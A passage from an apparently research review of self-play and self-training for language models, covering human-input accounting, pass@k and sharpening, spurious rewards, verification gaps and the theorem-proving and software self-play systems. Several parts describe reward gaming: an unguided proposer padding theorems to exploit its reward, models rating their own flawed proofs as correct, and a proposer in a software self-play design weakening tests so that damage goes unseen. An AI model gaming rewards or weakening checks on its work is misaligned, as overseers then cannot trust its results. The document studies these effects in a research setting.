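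In SPICE, a 2025 system from Bo Liu and colleagues, the proposer writes questions from documents in a large corpus, and the correct answers come from the same documents. As in R-Zero, the proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about half the time, but in SPICE success means matching the answer from the document.

Yu and colleagues compare these systems on the average of nine maths and general benchmarks:

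| Outside input | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training (base model) | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| No human problems (R-Zero) | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| About 2,300 human problems (R-Few) | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| About 11,600 human problems (R-Few) | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| Document corpus (SPICE) | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| 232,000 human problems, no self-play (General-Reasoner) | 54.3 | 56.0 |

In R-Few, the first 2,300 examples added 1.7 points to R-Zero's result on the smaller model and 1.4 on the larger, and the next 9,300 added another 0.8 and 1.6. The documents used in SPICE added 3.2 and 1.7 points. SPICE's developers reported its scores themselves, so small differences between SPICE and R-Few mean little.

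On the 8B model, R-Few slightly outscored General-Reasoner with a twentieth of the human data. That lead depends on one benchmark, AMC, an American school maths competition. Without it, the averages are 54.8 for R-Few and 54.9 for General-Reasoner. Matching General-Reasoner with so much less human data would still be impressive, but R-Few fell far short of it on the 4B model.

Yu and colleagues also did not train a control model on the 2,300 or 11,600 human problems without self-play, so part of R-Few's advantage over R-Zero may be the ordinary benefit of practising on good problems with correct answers. R-Few also had a short round of fine-tuning to teach the proposer the right format, and removing it lowered scores by 1.9 points in maths and 1.0 on the general benchmarks.

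The choice of human examples also affects what the model gets better at. When Yu and colleagues drew the examples from a single subject, the model generally improved most in that subject, though maths examples helped across many subjects. A developer could use this to steer a loop towards a particular subject. Evaluators therefore need to record the subject of the examples as well as their number.

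Zhao and colleagues replaced Absolute Zero's self-written starting pool with human-written programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises. Coding scores started higher than in the standard run but levelled off at roughly the same point, and maths scores were lower.

Bailey and colleagues found a much larger effect. Their proposer normally sees an unsolved theorem and writes an easier one that might help with it. In one run they removed both the theorem and the guide, so the proposer just invented theorems. It wrote plenty of problems that the solver could learn from, but the solver proved no more of the target theorems than it did with ordinary reinforcement learning. Restoring the targets without the guide produced most of the full system's advantage. Adding the guide raised the estimated long-run share of theorems solved from 65.5% to 67.1%. The test favoured a proposer that could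 see the targets, because success meant proving those same theorems. The proposer without targets may have improved the solver in ways that weren't measured. Still, the most valuable input here was the list of 3,323 target problems, which came without solutions.

### An account with four entries

These inputs have no common unit. Nobody knows how many labelled examples a day of prompt writing is worth, so a combined total would be misleading. An evaluator can instead separately report human examples, human hours, help from stronger models, and outside information from tools or documents. The published accounts describe the human work without giving hours, so the second column below lists what people did. Evaluation is left out unless it influenced the design.

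| System | Human examples | Human work | Stronger models | Tools and documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute Zero | One optional program | Prompts, banned modules, rewards, ten or so rejected variants | None | Python |
| R-Zero | None | Voting rule, filter, repetition penalty, number of rounds | None | None |
| R-Few | About 2,300 or 11,600, with answers | Prompts, difficulty limits, format training | None | None |
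| Pu and colleagues | Up to 32 starting tasks | Data gate, rewards, an invented language | None | Python or a custom interpreter |
| Self-Guided Self-Play | 3,323 target problems, without proofs | Guide's prompt rewritten after reading output, ban on one command | 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, filtering by GPT-5 mini and two provers | Lean |

The last column combines program results and outside knowledge, which an evaluator should describe separately. A Python interpreter can show a model what a program does, but it contains no facts about history or medicine. A search engine or a document corpus can supply knowledge that the base model never had. *Agent0* describes its agents as learning "without external data", which is reasonable for a system whose tool is a Python interpreter but would be misleading for one that reads documents.

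Recording when each input arrived also helps. A prompt written once may serve for millions of problems, so the human effort per problem is close to zero. Rewriting the prompt whenever the proposer fails in a new way is continuing supervision, and the hours it takes may grow with the length of the run. If Bailey and colleagues could move their guide to another subject without changing its prompt, their original effort would look like one-time work. If every subject needed its own long test run, people would still be doing an important part of the work.

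Finally, an evaluator can estimate how much a listed human input contributes by removing it and running the loop again. A single filter on the training data may matter more than many small conveniences.

### Should pretraining count?

The strongest reason to count pretraining as human input is that the same loop gives very different results with different base models. Absolute Zero's gain on the coder version of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, was about three times its gain on Llama-3.1-8B. The proposer also must build its problems from what the model has already learned, much of which came from human textbooks, code and exam questions. AlphaZero, by contrast, started from random weights, and Minimo, the theorem-proving system, started from only the axioms of mathematics. Calling all of these systems "data-free" hides how much they differ in human input.

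The case against counting pretraining data is practical. Pretraining involves trillions of words, so including them in the total would hide the difference between R-Few's 2,300 examples and R-Zero's none. Developers have also already paid for pretraining, so it no longer limits how fast they can improve an existing model. Estimating that speed requires knowing what further human input they would need. Two training methods that start from the same base model share the same pretraining, so they can still be compared fairly without counting it.

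Both arguments are right, but about different questions. A claim about what AI could learn without people should count pretraining as human input, while a claim about the next improvement to a particular model can leave it out. A sensible report would name the base model and any later fine-tuning on a separate line above the four entries, and would replace "zero data" with something like "no human-written problems after pretraining". Fine-tuning in the subject being tested deserves particular attention because, for example, Bailey and colleagues' solver could already prove many theorems before self-play began.

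Removing the influence of pretraining is difficult. Pu and colleagues designed their small language partly for this purpose, with 15 operations, such as ADD and MAX, and a single whole number as the result of every valid expression. Yet the base model scored about 53% before any training, presumably because it had learned the meanings of words like "add" and "max" in pretraining. With the gate on, self-play raised this to between 60% and 63%, a much smaller gain than in Python, where accuracy started at 14%. That might mean the loop depends on knowledge from pretraining, but the higher starting score also left less room to improve. A better test would keep the loop fixed and vary the base model's pretraining data, which is most practical with models such as OLMo-2, whose developers have published the training data.

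## Do the gains add new abilities or make existing ones more reliable?

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or by making it answer correctly more often on problems it already solved occasionally. Researchers call the second effect sharpening. The scores reported for Absolute Zero and R-Zero don't show which effect occurred, because average accuracy rises either way. The difference matters for forecasting how much a self-training loop can improve a model. A loop that only sharpens stops producing gains once the model reliably gives the best answers it could already produce, whereas one that adds abilities could keep improving the model.

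Most of the evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written problems with known answers. Self-play updates the solver in much the same way, so the findings probably apply there too. However, a proposer that writes good intermediate problems might help a solver progress further than a fixed set of problems would.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

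pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 0.02 and a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98^100, or about 0.87. If training raises its pass@1 to 0.5, the model becomes 25 times as likely to succeed on its first attempt. It may still have gained no new ability, since the untrained model would usually have found a solution within 100 attempts.

Evaluators do not know p, so they draw n attempts (at least k of them), count the c correct ones and compute

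1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those picks that contain only wrong answers. With ten attempts, two of them right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 0.78. This longer formula is unbiased, while putting the observed 20% into the first formula gives 0.67 and produces estimates that are too low on average.

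A benchmark's pass@k is an average over its problems, so two models' curves can cross. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a trained version always solves 80% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model scores 80% on single attempts and the base model 2%, but the base model catches up at about 80 attempts and scores higher beyond that.

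### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossing in real models. In maths, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and three Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with their reinforcement-trained versions. They used six benchmarks, ranging from school arithmetic to the 2024 AIME, and drew up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when allowed one attempt, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on questions about images showed the same pattern.

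They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed its scores on 821 competition problems kept out of training:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, while the drop at 256 attempts was about 43 problems. However, the drop was small at first and depended on the training algorithm. Three of the six algorithms tested ended level with the base model at 256 attempts or up to 0.6 points above it.

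Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained by distillation, that is, on a stronger model's written solutions. In contrast to the earlier results, this model far outperformed its base model however many attempts they allowed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also reports progress on problems the base model could not solve, but its method relies on small hints from a teacher, so neither result shows what a model can achieve alone.

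Guessing complicates all of these comparisons. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. With four multiple-choice options, 16 random guesses would include the right answer 99% of the time. Guessing probably inflates the base model's score more at large k, because its answers vary more. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, which a model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On the school arithmetic test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model, but six problems are too few to settle much.

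Code and formal proofs give clearer results because a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a thorough set of tests or a proof checker.

### Why self-training might only sharpen

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) sets out a theory of how a model could improve without outside feedback. A theorem called the data-processing inequality implies that a model cannot create information by reworking its own output, but it may hold information that it rarely uses. Models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one, and training can use that judgement to change what they write.

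Let π_base(y | x) be the base model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, and let r(y | x) be the score that the model itself gives that response. A common form of reinforcement learning then aims for a new model, π, with

π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y | x) / β)

where β controls how close the new model stays to the old one. The simplest score is the logarithm of the response's own probability. With β = 1, the formula then squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. Three responses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As β shrinks, the model approaches always giving its favourite response.

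Reinforcing a model's most common answer raises accuracy when that answer is right, but when it is wrong, the model gradually loses a right answer that it used to give some of the time. Pass@1 can therefore rise across a benchmark while pass@256 falls. R-Zero's majority vote carries the same risk on every problem.

The formula also only rescales the probabilities that the base model already gives to responses. A response with zero probability stays at zero, and a one-in-a-million response will almost never be sampled, so training will almost never reward it. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that basic self-training depends on what they call coverage, the probability that the base model gives to good responses. They also show that a method that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this dependence.

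The information argument applies to R-Zero but not to Absolute Zero, because running Python code can give the model new information. A loop with a grounded reward could therefore add knowledge in principle, though the solver still learns only from its own attempts.

### Evidence of new abilities

The best-known challenge to the sharpening view is ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for thousands of steps. Its developers reported that training expanded the set of problems the model could solve, especially where the starting model was weak. Progress stalled after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) restarted it by raising the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. A solution that turns up on average once in 200 attempts has about an 8% chance of appearing among 16 attempts and a 92% chance among 512. Their analysis also found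 that correct answers missing from a batch can lose probability, and that large batches reduce this loss. They conclude that some apparent limits of reinforcement learning come from the training setup.

In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) tested ProRL's second version and 19 other released models more strictly. Yang divided each gain into three parts: finishing an answer before the length limit, being right once finished, and "reach". Reach is the gain from problems on which the starting model finished eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus the loss from problems on which the trained model did so. On physics problems, at the length limit used in training, ProRL's whole gain came from finishing in time. No model's reach exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and the result held for five of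 them.

That is strong evidence against large hidden gains in these models, but the test leaves out some possible gains. All 20 started from models that had already learned long reasoning, largely through distillation, so there may have been less to add. The definition of reach also excludes problems where the starting model ran out of space. Counting those problems as unsolved raises ProRL's reach to 6.7 points.

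Two results from 2026 are much harder to explain as sharpening. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* sorted problems into five levels of difficulty in a controlled setting. The base model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16. *AuXSpec* describes a 27B model that writes program specifications, which a computer checks by running them. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 88.2% of problems in 8 attempts, more than the 85.7% its starting version solved in 256, and it reached 96.3% in 256. The gap was still narrowing, so the starting model would probably have solved a few more with extra attempts.

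Evidence from agents is more modest. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training on search tasks let the agent solve five new problems in each of two sets of search questions, but it lost the ability to solve one in each. The training made no net difference in maths. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen. However, sixteen attempts are few for this comparison, since the base models that Yue and colleagues tested often needed far more to catch up.

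Counting the problems that only one of the two models solved makes these results easier to compare:

| Test | Only before training | Only after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (Yue and colleagues) | 4 | 0 |
| Sample of coding problems (Yue and colleagues) | 4 | 1 |
| Maths, after training on search (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*) | 3 | 3 |
| Two sets of search questions (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*) | 2 | 10 |
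| Program specifications (*AuXSpec*) | 1 | 33 |

A single training run can add the ability to solve some problems and remove the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual maths problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number, so overall pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) fell. A fall in pass@256 can therefore hide real learning on some problems.

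### Combining skills

Some of the largest gains come from combining known skills. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested a model on writing simulations of bouncing objects. The model's success rate on combinations of features it had not seen together, such as a moving box with gravity, rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70%. Its success rate on a different kind of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths, stayed near zero. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. An 8B model trained this way scored 74%, compared with 46% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

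A model may need to see examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to build longer combinations. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part chains to chains of up to five parts, but only if earlier fine-tuning had included two-part examples. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had each separate skill. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found large gains on longer chains in models that had also started with combined examples.

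When a problem takes many steps, making each step more reliable can be hard to distinguish from adding a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of a complete solution is about one in a million, and 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises each step to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. This would look like a new ability on pass@k, although training had only made familiar steps more reliable. Yang's results are consistent with this explanation. In a sample of physics problems that the trained models got right more often, Yang's check identified 26 decisive steps, and all 26 appeared somewhere in the starting models' attempts.

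A safety evaluator should care about the 36% whatever its cause, because the model can now do something it almost never did before. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next. Making known steps more reliable can let the model complete many longer tasks, but it won't add a step that the model never takes. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a model with a trillion weights, reports that harder problems extended what the model could do, but that training could not go beyond the model's knowledge from pretraining.

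### Rewards that carry no information

Some gains need no useful reward at all. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with five different rewards. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and gained the following after 300 steps:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
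| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance (a coin toss) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

For Qwen, rewarding the majority-vote answer, as R-Zero does, worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, but so did rewarding wrong ones. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards. Even for Qwen, the effect was smaller on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Rewarding correct answers worked clearly better there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

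Random rewards push each word's probability up as often as down, but they can still change a model because the training algorithm limits how far an update can move that probability, typically to within 20% of its old value. A word with a probability of 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which it can never reach, so the limit sometimes stops a decrease but never an increase. A word at 50% has limits at 40% and 60%, and their effects roughly cancel out. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the consistent gains disappeared.

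In this model, one such habit was writing Python code in its reasoning, even though it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards. Answers with code were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. Making the untrained model open with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15 points, about half the gain from training on correct answers.

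Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame the leak of test problems into the model's pretraining data, known as contamination. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, both rates were zero. They found similar signs in the Qwen3 family, which includes the models on which R-Zero made its largest gains. They also attributed much of the apparent improvement to formatting, because the untrained model scored far better without the official chat template.

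They then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Only correct rewards gave steady progress on these problems. Random rewards gave erratic results, and rewarding wrong answers wrecked the model's performance. Qwen trained with correct rewards scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Llama did not, so the benefit of correct rewards also depended on the base model.

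Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports evidence from Qwen's internal layers that uninformative rewards trigger recall of memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) instead attributes the effect of random rewards mainly to a change in how widely the model spreads its probability. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, adds the possibility that strong models are less affected by bad rewards, and leaves the question open. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two versions of OLMo-2, one with slightly more training, learned from identical answers and identical random rewards but ended up with different results. The effect therefore depends partly on the model being trained, so a result from one model may not hold for another.

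### The control an evaluator needs

The main results of R-Zero and Absolute Zero don't include a run with random rewards. Such a run would serve as a control if it used the same base model, prompts, problems and number of steps. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, subtracting the gain from random rewards leaves 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain. In a self-play loop, the evaluator can keep the proposer's problems and randomise the solver's rewards. The evaluator should test both the original and random-reward runs on problems that are freshly generated or newer than the base model, and repeat the comparison on a second model family.

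The placebo run cannot separate sharpening from new ability, because a correct reward can also just sharpen existing abilities. To tell the two apart, the evaluator has to draw hundreds of attempts from the base model, with the same length limit and the base model's best prompt, and list which problems each model solves. If only the trained model appears to solve a problem, the evaluator then has to draw fresh attempts at it from both models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) shows the risk of skipping this step. It picked out eight problems that one trained model had solved within 16 attempts and two other models had not. The trained model's accuracy on them was 9.4% in those first 16 attempts and 3.6% over 256.

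## Why do the gains level off, and does more scale help?

Self-play loops tend to improve a model quickly and then slow down. R-Zero's Qwen models, for example, made most of their gains in the first of three rounds. One cause is that the model can no longer detect its remaining mistakes. Another is that the proposer stops generating problems that improve the solver. A larger model or a longer run might help with both, but few researchers have had the computing power to test this.

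### The generation–verification gap

When nothing outside the model checks its answers, a loop depends on how well the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this ability into a number. The model answers each question many times, checks every answer and discards those it rates as wrong. The generation–verification gap is then

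gap = accuracy of the answers it keeps − accuracy of all its answers

A gap of zero means checking did not help, and a negative gap means the model tended to keep the wrong answers. The relative gap divides the gap by the most the model could have gained, which is 100% minus its original accuracy. Song and colleagues calculate the relative gap for each question and then average the results.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 50 are right, 30 contain mistakes it can spot and 20 contain mistakes it can't. Checking leaves 70 answers, 50 of them right, so accuracy rises from 50% to 71%. The gap is 21 points and the relative gap is 43%. If the model is then trained until it reproduces those 70 answers in the same proportions, its only mistakes in the next round are ones it can't spot. Checking removes nothing, so the gap is zero and accuracy stays at 71% no matter how many more rounds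 are run. An answer key would have removed all 50 wrong answers in the first round.

Real models are less tidy, so Song and colleagues measured the gap directly. They drew 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, and had each model check each of its own answers once. They tried several kinds of check, including a score out of ten with a short written justification. These are the results for that check on the school maths problems of GSM8K, counting an answer as accepted if it scored at least 8:

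| Qwen1.5 model | Accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Relative gap (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5B | 11.3 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| 1.8B | 32.8 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 4B | 50.2 | 2.1 | 6.9 |
| 7B | 53.2 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 14B | 63.9 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 32B | 70.3 | 1.8 | 8.4 |
| 72B | 74.6 | 2.5 | 15.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the relative gap grows roughly with the logarithm of the computing power used in pretraining. The table mostly fits this, apart from a dip at 7B. But the gap in points hardly changes from 4B upwards. The 72B model removed a larger share of its errors mainly because it had fewer errors left. The pattern also did not hold in two of the three families of chat and instruction-tuned models they tried, and those are the models people use.

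They then varied the strength of each role separately. A stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger answerer narrowed it, because its mistakes were harder to detect. So when one model plays both roles, training may make it a better checker but also make its mistakes harder to detect.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below 1 point for every model, presumably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, most models gained nothing from checking their own answers, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Qwen2-72B was an exception, improving from 9% to 26%. Checking has to be easy for the particular model, and Song and colleagues suspect that smaller models had seen plenty of marked maths in pretraining but very little marked sudoku.

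### What happens when the gap closes

Song and colleagues ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen1.5 models, from 7B to 72B. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as fast in the largest model as in the smallest. On harder maths problems, this took about four rounds. Pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the models lost some right answers they had previously found only occasionally.

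Two further runs with the 7B model help explain why. Pass@k did not fall when the verifier was an answer key, but it still fell when the verifier was the 72B model, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers and training reinforced them. A better verifier that still makes mistakes may therefore only delay the fall in pass@k.

Chen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in an experiment without any training. Models from three companies repeatedly revised their own answers, and the amount they changed fell by 55% over ten revisions. A single outside check at the third revision increased the amount of change again. Chen and colleagues also observe that self-improvement results are strongest on tasks with the strongest checks. Proof checkers do best, followed by running code, then trained judges, then a model's own confidence. They call this a qualitative pattern rather than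 a measured law.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) limited each answer and each check to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Newer models can reason for much longer. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), longer reasoning raised the score for finding faulty steps in advanced maths from 61 to 75 for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Running many short checks with the smaller gpt-oss-20B had little effect.

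In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the gap from closing by using more computing power for checking. They wanted to train a model to write proofs in ordinary language, which proof-checking software can't verify. When the model checked its own proofs, it tended to rate them correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws.

Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained a verifier to predict those scores. The verifier could give a bad proof the right score but invent the fault, so they also trained a model to check whether the reported faults were real. Later they ran both checks many times on each new proof. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score, and if no report of a fault held up, it received 1. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. They trained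 the next verifier on the automatic labels, which replaced human labels entirely in the last two iterations.

The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. For the hardest problems, it started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes a 2026 system that also trains its proof writer against a model verifier. That system passed the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO and the 2026 US olympiad.

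These results show that training and extra checking can widen the gap, so it is not a fixed property of a model. They don't show how long the gap can keep widening. DeepSeek's verifier started from expert scores, and the math problems came from human contests. Only two iterations ran without human labels, which is too few to reveal whether the verifier's errors build up.

### Self-Guided Self-Play

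A proof checker such as Lean never accepts a wrong proof, so a loop built on one avoids undetected mistakes. Such loops can still stall, because a solver that never proves a theorem gets no reward. Bailey and colleagues designed Self-Guided Self-Play to test how far a proposer that supplies easier theorems can overcome this. They measured how many of their 3,323 theorems the 7B model could eventually prove.

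The solver, proposer and guide start as copies of one model, and each round works like this:

1. The solver makes eight attempts at every theorem on the list.
2. For each theorem it has never proved, the proposer writes one easier, related theorem, and the solver makes eight attempts at that too.
3. Lean checks all the proofs.
4. The guide, which stays fixed throughout, scores each new theorem from 0 to 8 for relevance and clarity.
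5. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only of theorems that it proved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trains on its own reward.

If the solver proves a new theorem in a share s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

(1 − s) × the guide's score

The reward is zero if the solver never proves the theorem or if the theorem is among the easiest 30% in that round. A theorem that the solver proves once in eight attempts and the guide scores 6 gets a reward of 0.875 × 6 = 5.25. An equally hard theorem that the guide scores 0 for being convoluted gets no reward. The system then rescales each round's rewards to run from 0 to 1.

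Bailey and colleagues compared self-play with the best of three reinforcement-learning methods that practised on the same list of theorems without a proposer. They estimate that self-play would eventually prove about 7% more of the theorems than this baseline, and it passed the baseline's estimated ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds and 6.3 million attempts, the 7B model had proved more of the list than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, which is almost 100 times larger, did with four attempts at each theorem.

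The comparison with the larger model is uneven because the small model had by then made 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. A theorem counted as solved once the small model had proved it a single time. The result shows that long practice on a fixed list can make up for a large difference in size. A score on the training list can't show whether the small model became better at proving other theorems. It did become more reliable on the list itself, since the share of theorems it could prove within eight attempts rose steadily.

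Self-play also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that the baseline failed to prove. Some of that advantage comes from selecting theorems on which the baseline had failed, because a second baseline run might have proved a few of them. Self-play also had 8 million attempts, compared with the baseline's 4 million.

### How the proposer goes wrong

Without the guide, the proposer learned to write contrived theorems. More than 80% of them ended up with conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with fewer than 10% on the original list, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the usual length. The change became pronounced after about 4 million attempts, so a shorter experiment could have missed it. Adding clauses was probably an easy way to adjust a theorem's difficulty without making it more useful. The unguided proposer supplied more theorems of suitable difficulty than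 the guided one, but its solver proved fewer of the targets.

Leaving the proposer untrained prevented this, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer could write. The supply of useful problems shrank, and the system fell behind even the version with a trained proposer and no guide. All three versions beat the baseline.

The solver can also stall self-play. When Bailey and colleagues trained their solver with CISPO, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, its attempts at a given theorem became nearly identical. It then proved most theorems either every time or never, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone. Even a loop with a sound filter and a varied solver can stall if little of what passes the filter is new.

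A proposer can also be rewarded for invalid problems if the system treats every failure as a sign of difficulty. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes a loop that first checks whether a problem is valid. For integration, where a program can check validity exactly, the generated problems improved a 4B solver and remained hard for stronger ones. The same check found invalid problems in collections that other methods had labelled by majority vote.

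### Estimating where a loop will stop

No one can run a loop forever, so Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the results and read the ceiling from it:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of theorems proved at least once after C attempts, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the curve approaches as attempts increase without limit. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the loop has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

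For example, if R₀ = 45%, A = 67%, C_mid = 1 million and B = 1, then R is 56% after 1 million attempts (45 + 22/2) and 61.5% after 3 million (45 + 22/1.33). Going from 8 million to 100 million attempts adds only about 2 points. The ceiling, A, is close to the published one, but the other values are only illustrative.

A quite different ceiling can fit nearly the same data. The last column below uses A = 72%, C_mid = 1.79 million and B = 0.64:

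| Attempts | Share proved, ceiling of 67% | Share proved, ceiling of 72% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | 56.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 million | 61.5% | 60.7% |
| 8 million | 64.6% | 64.5% |
| 100 million | 66.8% | 70.1% |

The two curves stay within 0.8 points of each other from 1 million to 8 million attempts, although their ceilings are 5 points apart. A fitting program could still tell them apart, but only if the data are smooth and real loops follow this formula exactly, and no theory implies that loops must follow it.

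To check their fit, Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve 100 times on random halves of the data, and the estimated ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%. They also refitted it without the last 30% of the data, which lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. The first check is a weak test of extrapolation, because each random half still contains points from the end of the run. The second is a better test, but a mild one, because the full run is only about 1.4 times as long as the part they kept.

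The full system's estimated ceiling was 67.1%, several points above anything the run achieved. The baseline proved 1,977 theorems, or 59.5% of the list. Even if self-play proved all of those plus a tenth of the rest, it had reached only about 63.5% after 8 million attempts. The guide's estimated benefit, 1.6 points over the version without it, is also not much larger than the uncertainty in each estimate. The system with the guide was ahead throughout training, which is better evidence that the guide helps.

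A fitted ceiling also describes a whole procedure rather than a model, since the same 7B model had a different ceiling with each version of the loop. Another change to the loop could raise it again. Some of the remaining theorems may also be false, in which case no method could reach 100%. The curve is most useful for deciding whether a longer run is worth paying for. It can also help researchers avoid judging a method too early, since STP, an earlier self-play system for Lean, was ahead of Self-Guided Self-Play until about 1 million attempts.

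### Larger models and larger runs

Bailey and colleagues kept model size fixed, so their experiment shows the effect of longer training but not the effect of a larger model. Results from smaller studies conflict on the effect of model size. Larger coder models gained more in Absolute Zero, while smaller models gained more in Tool-R0.

Self-play SWE-RL, from Meta and university researchers, is the largest run with a trained proposer among the systems described here. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 32B model on real software projects. As proposer, the model explores a project, works out how to run its tests, breaks some of the code and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. Automatic checks confirm that tests which passed before now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the failure.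 As solver, the model sees the broken code and what was removed from the tests, and must repair the code so that the original tests pass. Its failed repairs become new bugs for it to fix.

The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, and 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training it stayed ahead of a control that used the same projects and settings but learned from human-written problem descriptions and tests. This comparison is much better controlled than Absolute Zero's, which used rival models from different groups. People still wrote the projects, so the model could draw on a large amount of outside knowledge.

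Training on a fixed collection of bugs from earlier self-play worked less well than continuously generating new ones. Rewarding the proposer for bugs of the right difficulty worked about as well as rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too noisy to learn from.

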